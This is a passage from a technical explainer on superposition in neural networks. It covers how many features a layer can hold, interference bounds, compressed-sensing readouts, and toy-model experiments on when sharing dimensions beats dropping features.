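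Other set-ups give other values. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) had transformers memorise random labels and found only about 0.8 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) examined adapters, small sets of weights added to an already trained model, and reported a lower bound of 2 bits per parameter for one model. Probably no single value holds for every set-up, but these estimates all lie between about 0.8 and 4 bits per parameter.

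### One neuron against one fact

A neuron in our layer has 12,288 parameters, which could hold 24,576 bits at 2 bits per parameter, about 44,000 at 3.6, or about 10,000 at 0.8. All six attributes of an invented person take 47.6 bits, so at 2 bits per parameter the neuron could store the attributes of more than 500 people. A neuron that stored only one person's birth city would use less than a thousandth of its capacity.

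This comparison treats capacity as evenly divided among the parameters. The experiments measured whole models, and nobody has shown that a single neuron can hold 500 biographies. Facts don't have to be stored in neurons. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored as much per parameter with only attention layers as they did with feed-forward layers included.

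More direct evidence comes from one of Allen-Zhu and Li's larger models, which they trained on facts about ten million people. It stored about 2 bits per parameter, enough for most of those facts. The model had 20 layers of width 1,024, and each layer had four times as many neurons as its width, for a total of 20 × 4 × 1,024 = 81,920 neurons. There were 122 people for every neuron. The neurons were not gated, so each had 2 × 1,024 parameters. Giving every person a neuron would have taken 20 billion parameters, about 80 times as many as the model had.

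The experiment shows that gradient descent can store facts far more compactly than one item per neuron, but not that the model represented each person along a separate direction, which superposition would require.

A concept may also contain much more information than a birth date. A feature for dogs has to respond to thousands of different descriptions and affect predictions about food, walks and vets, so it might make good use of 24,576 bits. The case against dedicated neurons is therefore strongest for concepts that are rare and simple, such as the founding year of a small museum. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates that a founding year takes about 9 bits even when one knows the plausible range.

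### Training compute and the size of models

Developers could respond to the shortage by building larger models, but training compute limits how large they can be. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. Training a dense model therefore takes about six operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

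Meta had a budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train its largest Llama 3 model. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, about 405 billion parameters was the best size for that budget. By the formula, the budget is enough to train a model of that size on 15.6 trillion tokens. Training our single layer of ten million dedicated neurons on as many tokens would use 30 per cent of the budget, and training 32 such layers would use nearly ten times the budget.

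On a fixed compute budget, doubling a model's parameters also halves the number of tokens it can train on, so each rare concept appears half as often in training. In Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, showing the model each fact 100 times instead of 1,000 roughly halved the amount of knowledge stored per parameter. Beyond some size, adding neurons can therefore reduce how much a model learns about the rare concepts those neurons were meant to represent.

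A mixture of experts relaxes this limit too, because the amount of computation in training depends mostly on the parameters in use. Models have also grown with compute budgets. This growth suggests an objection to the economic explanation, which is that sufficiently large models will eventually have a neuron for each useful concept if the number of such concepts is finite.

Tests of factual knowledge suggest that models are still short of capacity. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity and tested open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of parameters, and this pattern explained 91 per cent of the variation among 93 models. Even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably name the field and one piece of work of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations. Newer models did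 not answer measurably more questions than older ones of the same size, so improvements in training have not obviously relieved the shortage. The study is a preprint by a single author, but its results agree with those of Allen-Zhu and Li in one respect: for mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted accuracy better than the number in use.

Testing models on facts can show that they still lack knowledge, but not how much useful knowledge there is. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits, which a 7-billion-parameter model could hold at 2 bits per parameter. Many models are far larger, which supports the objection but doesn't settle it, because the 2-bit figure assumes that the model stores knowledge compactly and sees every fact about 1,000 times in training. If the knowledge came in pieces of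 47.6 bits, there would be about 290 million pieces, four times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro has neurons. A model only a few times larger could then have a neuron for each piece, if it needed each piece in only one layer.

The web contains much more than Wikipedia and textbooks. If every token in DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion tokens of training text mentioned one concept, and the frequencies of concepts followed Zipf's law, even for the rarest ones, about 14 billion concepts would appear at least 100 times. That is nearly 200 times the number of neurons in the model. This estimate is very rough, because Zipf's law may fail for the rarest concepts and many of these concepts would be trivia, such as product serial numbers.

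A concept is worth representing only if it improves the model's predictions enough to justify the compute and parameters it uses. In a dense network, a dedicated neuron uses the same amount of both for every concept, but it improves predictions less when the concept is rarer, as with trivia. So for any compute budget, there is a frequency below which a concept doesn't justify its own neuron. A larger budget lowers this threshold, but the shortage of neurons would end only if the threshold fell below the frequency of every useful concept, and current models don't seem to have reached that point.

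## How can a layer hold more concepts than it has dimensions?

A layer of width m has room for only m mutually perpendicular directions, but when m is large, it has room for an enormous number of nearly perpendicular ones. This is the geometric basis for the third premise, that overlapping storage is possible. The number of features the layer can usefully hold also depends on how many are active at once and on the kind of readout used to recover them.

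### Nearly perpendicular directions

One way to find such directions is to choose them at random. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) set every coordinate to +1/√m or −1/√m with equal probability, which gives each direction length one. The dot product of two such directions is a sum of m terms, each +1/m or −1/m. Most of these terms cancel, so the dot product is typically small, with a standard deviation of 1/√m, or about 0.016 at a width of m = 4,096.

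Much larger overlaps are rare. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ, whether positively or negatively, is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are fewer than F²/2 pairs among F directions, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below F²e^(−mμ²/2). As long as this is at most 1, some set of F directions must keep every overlap within μ. The layer therefore has room for at least

F = e^(mμ²/4)

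directions that overlap by no more than μ. At a width of 4,096 and μ = 0.1, this is about 28,000. Doubling the width squares the number, to about 780 million, while allowing an overlap of 0.12 at the original width raises it to 2.5 million. This exponential growth is closely related to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984, which shows that F points can fit into a number of dimensions proportional to log F with the distances between them almost unchanged.

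A careful arrangement can do better than chance, but only up to a point. The Welch bound states that when F directions of length one share m dimensions, the largest overlap is at least

√[(F − m) ÷ (m(F − 1))].

For a million features at a width of 4,096, this is √[995,904 ÷ (4,096 × 999,999)], or about 0.016.

Shi and colleagues explain that the bound comes from an average. Consider a table with F rows and F columns that holds the dot product of every pair of directions. The F diagonal entries are all 1, because each direction has a dot product of 1 with itself. Since the directions have only m coordinates, the squares of all the entries must add up to at least F²/m. Subtracting the diagonal leaves at least F(F − m)/m across the F(F − 1) other entries, so the average squared overlap is at least (F − m) ÷ (m(F − 1)). The largest overlap must be at least the square root of this average.

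Random directions have an average squared overlap of about 1/m, which is almost exactly the minimum when F is much larger than m. Careful placement can therefore reduce the worst overlaps but hardly changes the average. A set of directions meets the Welch bound only if every pair overlaps by the same amount. The five directions of a regular pentagon do not meet it, since their worst overlap is 0.81 and the bound is 0.61.

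To measure how much placement helps, Guha used gradient descent to push as many as 32,000 vectors apart. Formulas fitted to his results give a largest overlap of about 0.025 for 32,000 vectors at a width of 4,096, compared with 0.088 for the best of 1,000 random sets. The Welch bound is 0.015.

Guha also measured overlaps between the token embeddings of dozens of open models. The overlaps clustered tightly around zero except in some models, mostly smaller ones, where the average was far from zero. For Llama 2 7B, which has a width of 4,096, the mean plus two standard deviations was 0.0645, about twice what random directions would give. He took this value as the maximum allowable overlap and estimated that the model has room for 40 million directions. The estimate is weak because the formula requires the largest overlap between any two directions, and some pairs of embeddings overlap by more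 than 0.0645. It also assumes that features are arranged like embeddings.

### How interference adds up

Suppose k features are active in a layer of width m, each with value 1 and a random direction, and we read a feature that is absent. The interference is a sum of k small dot products, some positive and some negative, so they partly cancel. Its typical size is √(k/m), so 100 active features at a width of 4,096 cause interference of about 10/64, or 0.16. If the 100 dot products had their typical size but all had the same sign, they would add up to about 1.6, more than the value of a feature that is present.

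Interference of 0.16 is usually harmless when we want to read one feature. If we count a feature as present when its reading exceeds 0.5, an absent feature is wrongly counted only about 7 times in 10,000. But among a million features, about 690 absent ones would be wrongly counted, nearly seven times the number that are really active. Reading all million features correctly takes a wider layer.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, worked out how wide it must be when both the directions and the set of active features are random:

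m ≈ k(√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(F − k)))²

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The first square root comes from the present feature with the most harmful interference, and the second from the absent feature with the most. The best cutoff is above 0.5 because far more features are absent than present. If 100 of a million features are present, the formula gives a width of about 6,900. At a width of 4,096, about 60 can be present. These numbers are approximate because the formula is exact only in the limit of very large k and F/k.

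If 300 features were active, roughly the number the Sonnet dictionaries suggest, the required width would be about 22,000, nearly three times that of Llama-3.1-70B. Real models may arrange their directions better than chance, and they may not need to read every feature. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer has only as many readouts as it has neurons, so it cannot extract every stored feature separately.

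Two other analyses from 2026 also find that the width has to grow roughly as k log F. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, considers a fixed set of active features, random directions, and values between −1 and 1. Without other noise, the error in every reading stays below ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

m ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2F/δ).

For our example, with ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, this is about 15,300. It is higher than 6,900 because it is guaranteed to hold for any distribution of values in the range. Vompa also simulated the readout 40,000 times for each of many combinations of settings, with up to 24 active features and widths from 64 to 512. A Gaussian approximation predicted the frequency of failures well when they were rare.

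A trained model's directions do not change from one input to the next. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives a result that fits this better, because only the active features are random. If the directions are spread evenly and overlap only slightly, a ReLU readout with suitable biases almost always identifies all the active features, as long as the number active is well below m/log F.

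All three results assume that features become active without regard to their directions. In real text, some features tend to occur together, and if their directions also overlap, interference can be much larger than √(k/m). Vompa acknowledges that language models may not satisfy his assumptions.

### Reading every combination

These results allow occasional failures, but Garg and colleagues require a single linear readout that works for every combination of up to k features.

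If a million features have random directions in a layer of width 4,096, activating the hundred whose directions overlap most positively with a particular readout produces a total interference of about 6, around forty times the typical amount.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give a smaller example with 50 directions in 25 dimensions, where every pair has an overlap of either +1/7 or −1/7. With three active features, interference can raise an absent feature's reading no higher than 3/7 and lower a present feature's reading no lower than 1 − 2/7 = 5/7, so any cutoff between these values separates them. With four active features, both readings can be 4/7, so no cutoff works for every combination. Most combinations interfere less than the worst case, and the paper illustrates one with six active features that a cutoff of 6/7 separates correctly.

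If an arrangement exists in which every overlap is as small as the Welch bound allows, then by this reasoning a layer of width 4,096 could handle any 32 active features out of a million. The limit is about half the square root of the width, so the width must grow as the square of the number of active features.

Garg and colleagues prove that this is nearly the best possible. For their upper bound on the required width, they again use random directions. If no overlap exceeds ε/k, then k active features with values between −1 and 1 cannot cause an error larger than ε. Setting μ = ε/k in the formula for random directions gives a sufficient width of

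m = 4k² ln F ÷ ε².

The lower bound has to rule out every possible arrangement, including those in which the direction used to read a feature differs from the direction that represents it. The proof supposes that the width is smaller than the bound and derives a contradiction:

1. Make a table of the dot products between every readout direction and every feature direction. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, because each readout has to respond to its own feature. The table's rank, which is the number of independent rows, is at most m.
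2. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that such a table must have a high rank if its other entries are all small. Since the rank is at most m, every sufficiently large group of features must contain a pair with interference above ε/k.
3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of linked points, then shows that there are many such pairs. Some readout must receive interference above ε/k from at least 2k different features.
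4. At least k of those features shift the reading in the same direction. Activating k of them together causes an error above ε.

When F is large enough relative to k, the width must therefore be at least proportional to (k²/log k) × log(F/k). This differs from the upper bound only by logarithmic factors. Adding a bias and a ReLU to the readout doesn't remove the limit, because a ReLU never reverses the order of two readings. If no cutoff separates present features from absent ones before the ReLU, none will afterwards.

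When a feature's readout direction can differ from the feature's own direction, the overlap between two features' directions does not by itself determine how much they interfere. To read "cat" without interference from "happy", the readout for "cat" must be perpendicular to the direction of "happy", but the directions of "cat" and "happy" can themselves overlap. Garg and colleagues construct a set of features that all have almost the same direction, and a linear readout still recovers them. This works only if the vectors are long. When feature and readout vectors all have lengths close to one, the directions of different features must again be nearly perpendicular.

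If a guarantee has to cover every combination of active features, sharing dimensions may save nothing. With 100 active features out of a million and ε = 0.5, the upper-bound formula gives 2.2 million dimensions, more than the one million needed to give each feature its own. With ten active features, it gives about 22,000. This kind of guarantee is therefore useful only when very few features are active.

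### Nonlinear readouts

A linear readout without a cutoff scores much worse on R², where always guessing the average scores zero. A feature that is active on one input in 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so interference of 0.16 is 16 times as large. A bound from Shi and colleagues implies that, for independent features with equal variance, the average R² of any linear readout is at most m/F, which is 0.4 per cent in our example. Giving 4,096 features their own dimensions and always guessing the average for the rest would reach the same average R².

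A cutoff largely solves this problem by setting most of the small readings to zero. This is compatible with the result that a ReLU cannot remove the k² limit, because Garg and colleagues allow an error of up to ε on every feature, whereas R² measures the error relative to the feature's own variation, which is tiny for a rare feature.

A more powerful decoder can consider all the features together. Compressed sensing studies how to do this kind of decoding, recovering a long list of numbers from fewer measurements when most of the numbers are zero. In a neural network, the F feature values form the list and the m activations are the measurements. Many lists would produce the same activations, so a standard method called basis pursuit chooses the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum, which favours lists with few active features. With suitable directions, including random ones, basis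 pursuit recovers every combination of k features exactly when the width m is proportional to k log(F/k).

Another method, matching pursuit, shows how a nonlinear decoder can need less width. It finds the feature that best matches the activation vector, subtracts that feature's contribution and repeats the search on the remainder. Correctly subtracted features no longer interfere with the others. A single linear readout cannot subtract features this way, so it receives interference from all the other active features.

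No decoder can distinguish two combinations of features that produce the same activations. For example, three directions in a plane can be set 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −0.5. The Welch bound shows that no other arrangement of three directions in a plane has a smaller worst overlap. When only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a ReLU recovers the values exactly. But the three directions add up to zero, so when all three features are active with equal values, the activation vector is the same as when none is active.

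Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate the problem with colours, using the three directions for red, green and blue. A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) has the same activation vector as a salmon pink with values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because the pink is the dark red plus 2/3 of each colour, and equal amounts of all three cancel. If at most two of the three features can be active, each vector represents only one colour.

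Small overlaps between pairs of directions are not enough to guarantee recovery, because sums of several directions must also remain distinct. Compressed sensing often relies on a stronger condition, the restricted isometry property, which requires the weighted sum of any small set of directions to have nearly the length it would have if the directions were perpendicular. Two different sparse combinations then can't produce the same vector.

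The width that our running example needs varies enormously with the readout and the combinations it must handle:

| Method for 1,000,000 features, 100 active | Approximate width |
|---|---|
| Compressed-sensing solver, typical combinations of non-negative features | 1,800 |
| Linear readout with a cutoff, random combinations | 6,900 |
| A separate dimension for each feature | 1,000,000 |
| Linear readout, every combination, error below 0.5 (sufficient width) | 2,200,000 |

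The first value comes from the formula 2k ln(F/k), which Li and colleagues quote from earlier work. It applies to exact activations without noise.

A single layer of neurons can read features only with a linear readout and a cutoff, but several layers could together perform something like matching pursuit. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative decoders of this kind, but nobody has established how far language models use them. Such a decoder would also need more computation, which would offset some of the saving from using fewer dimensions.

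Vompa's experiments with sparse autoencoders are tentative evidence that iterative decoding matters. He replaced the usual one-step encoder with 32 steps of matching pursuit. For the image model CLIP, this raised the share of variance explained from 70 to 76 per cent. For the language model Qwen3-4B, the share was already 99.9 per cent, but substituting the reconstructed activations for the originals now increased the model's prediction loss by 0.04 instead of 0.10. Eight or sixteen steps of a different iterative method made the loss worse than the one-step encoder did, so the gain cannot come simply from adding steps. These results concern how well an outside tool reconstructs activations, and the models themselves may not decode features this way.

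### The limit set by numerical precision

If activations had unlimited precision, even one of them could encode any number of yes-or-no features in its digits. Real activations have limited precision. Suppose that each lies between −R and R and that values closer together than δ are indistinguishable. Shi and colleagues note that the layer then has at most (1 + 2R/δ)^m distinguishable activation vectors, so the information it can carry about an input is at most

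m log₂(1 + 2R/δ) bits.

If each activation can take 256 distinguishable values, and so carry 8 bits, a layer of width 4,096 can carry at most 32,768 bits. A million independent features that are each present half the time would need a million bits, one per feature, so the layer could not represent them all with any choice of directions or decoder.

Rare features carry far less information. A yes-or-no feature present on one input in 10,000 carries about 0.0015 bits on average, because we can nearly always guess correctly that it is absent. A million such features carry about 1,470 bits in total, less than a twentieth of the layer's limit. Adding another million features while keeping 100 active at once would require only about 100 more bits. The limit applies to the information in each input's activations, not to the number of possible features, so the layer can hold a very large number of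 rare features without exceeding it.

In principle, 1,470 bits would fit in 184 activations of 8 bits each. A layer could come close to this by numbering the features and storing a list of the active ones. Each number would take 20 bits, so a list of 100 would fit in 250 activations. But as Vompa points out, a small error in a stored number can turn it into the number of an unrelated feature. If features are represented as directions instead, a small error in the activations changes each feature's reading only slightly.

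Li and colleagues describe another compact code. It numbers the features and stores the coefficients of a polynomial that is zero only at the numbers of the active ones. For 100 active features, it needs just 200 coefficients. But one coefficient is the product of the squares of the active features' numbers, which has more than a thousand digits for 100 typical features out of a million. A code based on directions needs more coordinates but works with numbers of ordinary precision.

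## When does sharing a neuron cost less than leaving a concept out?

Fitting extra features into a layer is worthwhile only if the interference they cause does less harm than leaving them out. The fourth premise of the economic explanation is that this is true when features are rare. A layer with one dimension and two features shows why.

### Two features in one dimension

Suppose the features are "the text is in French" and "the text mentions a dog". Each is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. To calculate an arrangement's error, we take the squared difference between each feature's value and its reading, average it over inputs, and add the two averages.

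The layer could store French alone and always read dog as 0. The dog reading is then wrong by 1 whenever a dog appears, so the average error is p.

Alternatively, the layer could give the features opposite directions and use a ReLU readout. This fails only when French and dog are both present, because they cancel and both read as absent, giving an error of 2. This happens with probability p², so the average error is 2p².

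When both features have frequency p = 0.05, leaving dog out gives a loss of 0.05 and sharing gives a loss of 0.005. The two losses are equal at p = 1/2, and sharing gives the smaller loss at every lower frequency. Making both features ten times rarer divides the loss from omission by ten and the loss from sharing by a hundred.

Shi and colleagues, who use this example, point out that a layer without a dog feature can reduce its error by reading the feature as its average value, p, instead of 0. The error is then p(1 − p), or 0.0475 at p = 0.05. With only this refinement, the break-even point falls to one third. But the shared dimension can use a constant too. When its activation is zero, the readout can give each feature a value equal to the small probability that both are present. With both refinements, the break-even point returns to one half.

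The features may also differ in frequency. If French appears with probability p₁ and dog with probability p₂, sharing gives a loss of 2p₁p₂ and leaving dog out gives a loss of p₂. Sharing therefore gives the lower loss whenever French is active less than half the time (p₁ < 1/2), however rare dog is.

Importance changes the result more. If an error about dogs matters only a tenth as much as an error about French, leaving dog out gives an expected loss of 0.1p₂, while sharing gives 1.1p₁p₂. Sharing therefore has the lower loss only if French appears in fewer than one input in eleven, because every collision also causes an error about French, the more important feature.

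### The toy-model experiments

Elhage and colleagues tested whether trained networks would arrive at such arrangements. Their network takes a list f of F feature values, compresses it into m numbers and tries to rebuild the list:

h = Wf

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of W is one feature's direction. The readout takes the dot product of h with that same direction, adds a bias and applies a ReLU. Training minimises the loss

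I₁(f₁ − f̂₁)² + I₂(f₂ − f̂₂)² + I₃(f₃ − f̂₃)² + …

averaged over inputs, where the experimenters choose each feature's importance I. In their artificial data, a feature is zero with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1.

Without the ReLU, the network keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, however rare the features are. Representing another feature would add at least as much error through interference as it removed. With the ReLU, when only one feature is active, negative interference on the others causes no error because the ReLU turns negative readings into zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive interference, but it shrinks the readings of features that are present.

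In one experiment by Elhage and colleagues, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network represented only the five most important. As the features became rarer, the less important ones began to share dimensions, at first in opposite pairs, and eventually even the most important ones did. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved much the same way.

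To separate the effects of rarity and importance, they returned to two features in one dimension. One feature had an importance of 1, and the extra feature had an importance r between 0.1 and 10. They also varied p, the probability that a feature is active, from 1 down to 0.01, and trained ten networks for each combination of r and p. The extra feature either took the dimension for itself, shared it with the other feature or was left out. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp.

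We can see why by comparing the losses of the natural arrangements. If we leave out the biases and use weights of 1 and −1, they are:

| Arrangement | Loss |
|---|---|
| Drop the extra feature | rp/3 |
| Drop the other feature | p/3 |
| Store the two as opposites | (1 + r)p²/6 |

The 3 appears because the average square of a random value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. When two features share the neuron as opposites and both are active, each reading is wrong by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6. If the extra feature is a tenth as important as the other, or ten times as important, sharing has the lowest loss when p is below about 0.18. If they are equally important, sharing has the lowest loss whenever p is below 1. This limit of 1 is higher than the limit of one half for on-off features because two unequal values cancel only partly. At each boundary two arrangements have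 equal loss, so the best arrangement jumps from one to the other.

Shi and colleagues cite a comment by Tom McGrath, published with the original paper, that identifies an arrangement missing from the table. When two features are both common and important, they can have nearly the same direction, so the network can read only their total. For equally important features, the loss is then p/3 − p²/4, which is lower than the loss for opposites once p exceeds 4/7. Sharing as opposites is therefore best in a smaller region than the three-way comparison suggests.

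Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. Over a wide range of feature frequencies, the networks stored two features per dimension, in opposite pairs. When features were more common, some formed triangles in a plane or tetrahedra in three dimensions, which hold fewer than two features per dimension. When features were rarer, some formed pentagons in a plane, which hold two and a half features per dimension. These groups tended to lie in perpendicular parts of the layer, so features in different groups did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these regular shapes were at least partly specific to the toy model.

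Five equal features in a plane, each active 5 per cent of the time, formed a regular pentagon. When the researchers made one feature more common, the others moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network left that feature out, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs. Because training in two dimensions was difficult, the researchers repeated it several times and kept the network with the lowest loss. The experiment is therefore better evidence of which arrangement is best than of what a single training run will find.

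None of these networks applies a nonlinear function to the m compressed numbers, so their dimensions are more like those of the residual stream than like neurons. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version to store ten features in five hidden neurons, each with a ReLU. When features were common, the neurons were monosemantic. As features became rarer, more neurons became polysemantic, and at some frequencies a network had both kinds. The weakness of this version is that the hidden ReLU doesn't help with the task. If the network is given a bias, it keeps every neuron positive, so the ReLU has no effect.

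### Dividing a layer's capacity among features

A network with many features has to decide how much room to give each one. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as a budget problem. They define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ · wᵢ)² ÷ [(wᵢ · w₁)² + (wᵢ · w₂)² + … + (wᵢ · w_F)²]

The denominator includes the feature's dot product with itself. Elhage and colleagues had called the same quantity "dimensionality". A feature perpendicular to all the others has a capacity of 1, and a feature with no direction has a capacity of 0. In an opposite pair, each feature has a capacity of 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81² ≈ 2.5, so each feature has a capacity of 2/5.

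The capacities in a layer of width m add up to at most m. The pair and the pentagon reach this limit, with totals of 1 and 2. Other arrangements can fall below it. For example, three directions in a plane at 0, 45 and 90 degrees have capacities of 2/3, 1/2 and 2/3, which add up to about 1.83 rather than 2.

Suppose that French and dog both have capacities between 0 and 1, and that a little more capacity would reduce the loss more for French than for dog. Moving some capacity from dog to French would then lower the total loss, so the arrangement cannot be the best one. In the best arrangement, extra capacity must reduce the loss at the same rate for all partly represented features. A feature with a full dimension may have a higher rate, since it can't use any more capacity. A dropped feature may have a lower rate, since even its first bit of capacity would reduce the loss more elsewhere.

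This reasoning holds whatever the details of the network, provided that extra capacity never increases the loss and the network can realise any division of capacity within the limits. But it doesn't establish whether partly represented features will exist at all, which depends on how the benefit of capacity changes as a feature gets more of it.

### Diminishing returns and the kurtosis threshold

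Scherlis and colleagues answered this for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares. The target is

y = v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + v₃x₃² + …

where x₁ is the value of the first feature and v₁ its importance. The network has only m neurons. Each squares a weighted sum of the features, and the network adds the results and a constant. When two features share a neuron, squaring their sum produces a product such as x₁x₂, which the target doesn't contain. This is the interference in the model.

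If the features are independent, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the loss depends on one other property of their distribution, the kurtosis. This is the average of x⁴, where x is a feature's value, and is written κ here. Kurtosis is high when a feature's value is usually near its average but occasionally far from it.

From Scherlis and colleagues' formula for the marginal benefit, we can work out the total loss that a feature of importance v saves when it has capacity C:

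loss saved = (κ − 1)²v²C ÷ [(κ − 3)C + 2]

Giving a feature a full dimension saves (κ − 1)v², and giving it half a dimension saves (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) times as much. When κ = 3, this fraction is 1/2, so splitting a dimension between two equally important features saves the same amount as giving all of it to one of them. When κ = 11, the fraction is 5/6, and splitting saves 5/3 as much. When κ = 2, the fraction is 1/3, and splitting saves only 2/3 as much.

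Above the threshold of 3, each addition to a feature's capacity reduces the loss by less than the previous one, so it is better to spread capacity across features. Below 3, each addition reduces the loss by more than the previous one, which makes sharing unstable. If two features share a dimension and we move a little capacity from one to the other, further capacity becomes more useful to the feature that gained and less useful to the one that lost. The loss keeps falling as we move more, until one feature has the whole dimension or the other has nothing. The best arrangement below 3 therefore gives a full dimension to each of the m most important features and nothing to the rest.

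Their formulas give the following capacities for five features and two neurons:

| Importance | Capacity when κ = 11 | Capacity when κ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.40 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.00 | 0 |

In the column for κ = 11, slightly more capacity for any of the three features that share would reduce the loss at a rate of 0.83 per dimension. The most important feature's last increment of capacity reduces the loss at a rate of 2, and the least important feature's first increment would reduce it at a rate of only 0.02.

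Rarity matters in this model because it raises kurtosis. Take an on-off feature that is present with probability p, subtract its average and rescale it to have a variance of 1. Its kurtosis is

κ = 1 ÷ [p(1 − p)] − 3

This is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 18 at p = 0.05. It exceeds 3 when p(1 − p) is below 1/6, which means that p is below about 0.21. (It also exceeds 3 when p is above 0.79, because absence is then the rare event.)

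How rare a feature must be before sharing is better than leaving it out depends on the distribution of its values. Scherlis and colleagues also consider a feature that is active with probability p and, when active, takes a random value spread evenly around zero. Its kurtosis is 1.8/p, so sharing is better below p = 0.6. The threshold also depends on the task. With opposite directions and a ReLU readout, on-off features could share up to p = 0.5. That readout discards negative interference, whereas in the quadratic network an unwanted product adds to the error whatever its sign.

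Scherlis and colleagues tested how widely the pattern holds by training networks on their own task and on that of Elhage and colleagues, using quadratic, ReLU and GELU functions (GELU is a smoother relative of ReLU). In general, common features either had their own dimension or dropped out, while rare features of similar importance shared dimensions. In the quadratic model, capacity rose smoothly with importance, but in the model of Elhage and colleagues it often stayed near one half, as it does when two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that model still shared capacity even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which never happened in the quadratic model. The general pattern is therefore more reliable than any particular boundary between these outcomes.

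### From partial to full representation

These calculations involve few features, but a language model's layer may have thousands of dimensions and far more features. In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) studied what happens as these numbers grow. They trained the compression network of Elhage and colleagues at different widths on 10,000 equally important and common features, with an average of 50 active at a time.

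In narrow layers, the features split into two groups even though they were statistically identical. The layer represented one group with directions of substantial length and gave the other directions of almost zero length. As the width m grew, the layer represented more features, until at a critical width it represented all of them. The number of represented features exceeded m at every width tested, so the narrow networks made some features share dimensions while leaving others out.

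A calculation by Guo and colleagues shows why a network with rare features should always share to some extent. They start with m features on perpendicular directions and add one more, opposite to one of them. In their data, each feature was active with probability 0.005, and active features had values between 0 and 2. Representing the new feature removes an error of about 0.0066 and adds about 0.00003 from collisions with its partner. Later additions add more error, because a new feature in a crowded layer overlaps with many others and adds noise to all of their readings.

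Leaving a feature out costs the same at any width, while the interference from including it falls as the layer widens. Guo and colleagues found that the costs balance at a width proportional to

k ln(F/k)

where k is the average number of active features. The constant of proportionality is of order one and depends on how the features' values vary. For a million features with 100 active, k ln(F/k) is about 920, and with 300 active it is about 2,400. If the constant is close to one, a layer of width 4,096 could represent all million features in either case.

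Well below the critical width, most of the loss comes from missing features, and the loss grows in proportion to k. Well above it, the loss comes from interference, grows roughly as k² and halves when the width doubles. The same contrast between linear and quadratic growth appeared earlier with p and 2p², but this network has thousands of features.

The result disagrees with the quadratic model in one respect. The quadratic model gives identical features with a kurtosis above 3 the same capacity, m/F, however narrow the layer. In the ReLU networks of Guo and colleagues, some identical features received no capacity. A likely reason is that a ReLU readout has to filter out interference, so a feature needs a certain amount of capacity before its signal stands out. The first small amount of capacity would then help little, and returns would start to diminish only later.

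Features in real text vary in frequency. When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies moderately uneven, the rarest features were the last to get directions and the critical width rose, but the total loss fell because common features took up more room and received less interference. In one of their main examples, the nth feature's frequency is proportional to 1/n^0.2, which is much more even than the 1/n of Zipf's law, so it is uncertain where the transition would lie for the concepts in language.

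### Features that occur together

The formulas so far assume that features are independent. If French and dog have opposite directions and appear together with probability q, sharing produces an expected error of 2q, whatever the value of p, so there is no error if they never appear together. If they are independent, q is p², which is tiny for rare features. But suppose that each appears on 5 per cent of inputs, and that when one appears, the other does too 60 per cent of the time. Then q is 0.03, and sharing produces an expected error of 0.06, more than the 0.05 from leaving one out. For two equally common features, sharing produces less error than leaving one out only if each is absent more than half the time when the other is present.

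Small groups limit the damage from such collisions. Among 400 independent features that are each active 5 per cent of the time, about 20 are active on a typical input. But if the features are arranged in opposite pairs, and the pairs are perpendicular to one another, each feature gets interference only when its partner is active.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on sets of features that always became active together, and on sets in which only one feature could be active at a time. When there was enough room, the networks gave perpendicular directions to features that occurred together. With less room, they placed these directions close together, so that the features reinforced each other's readings. With less room still, they merged the features into one direction for their combined value. Features that never occurred together tended to have opposite directions. When three pairs of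 features that always occurred together shared a plane and the features were rare, their directions formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became more common, each pair gradually merged. A network can therefore use less room for features that occur together, but it loses some of the distinction between them.

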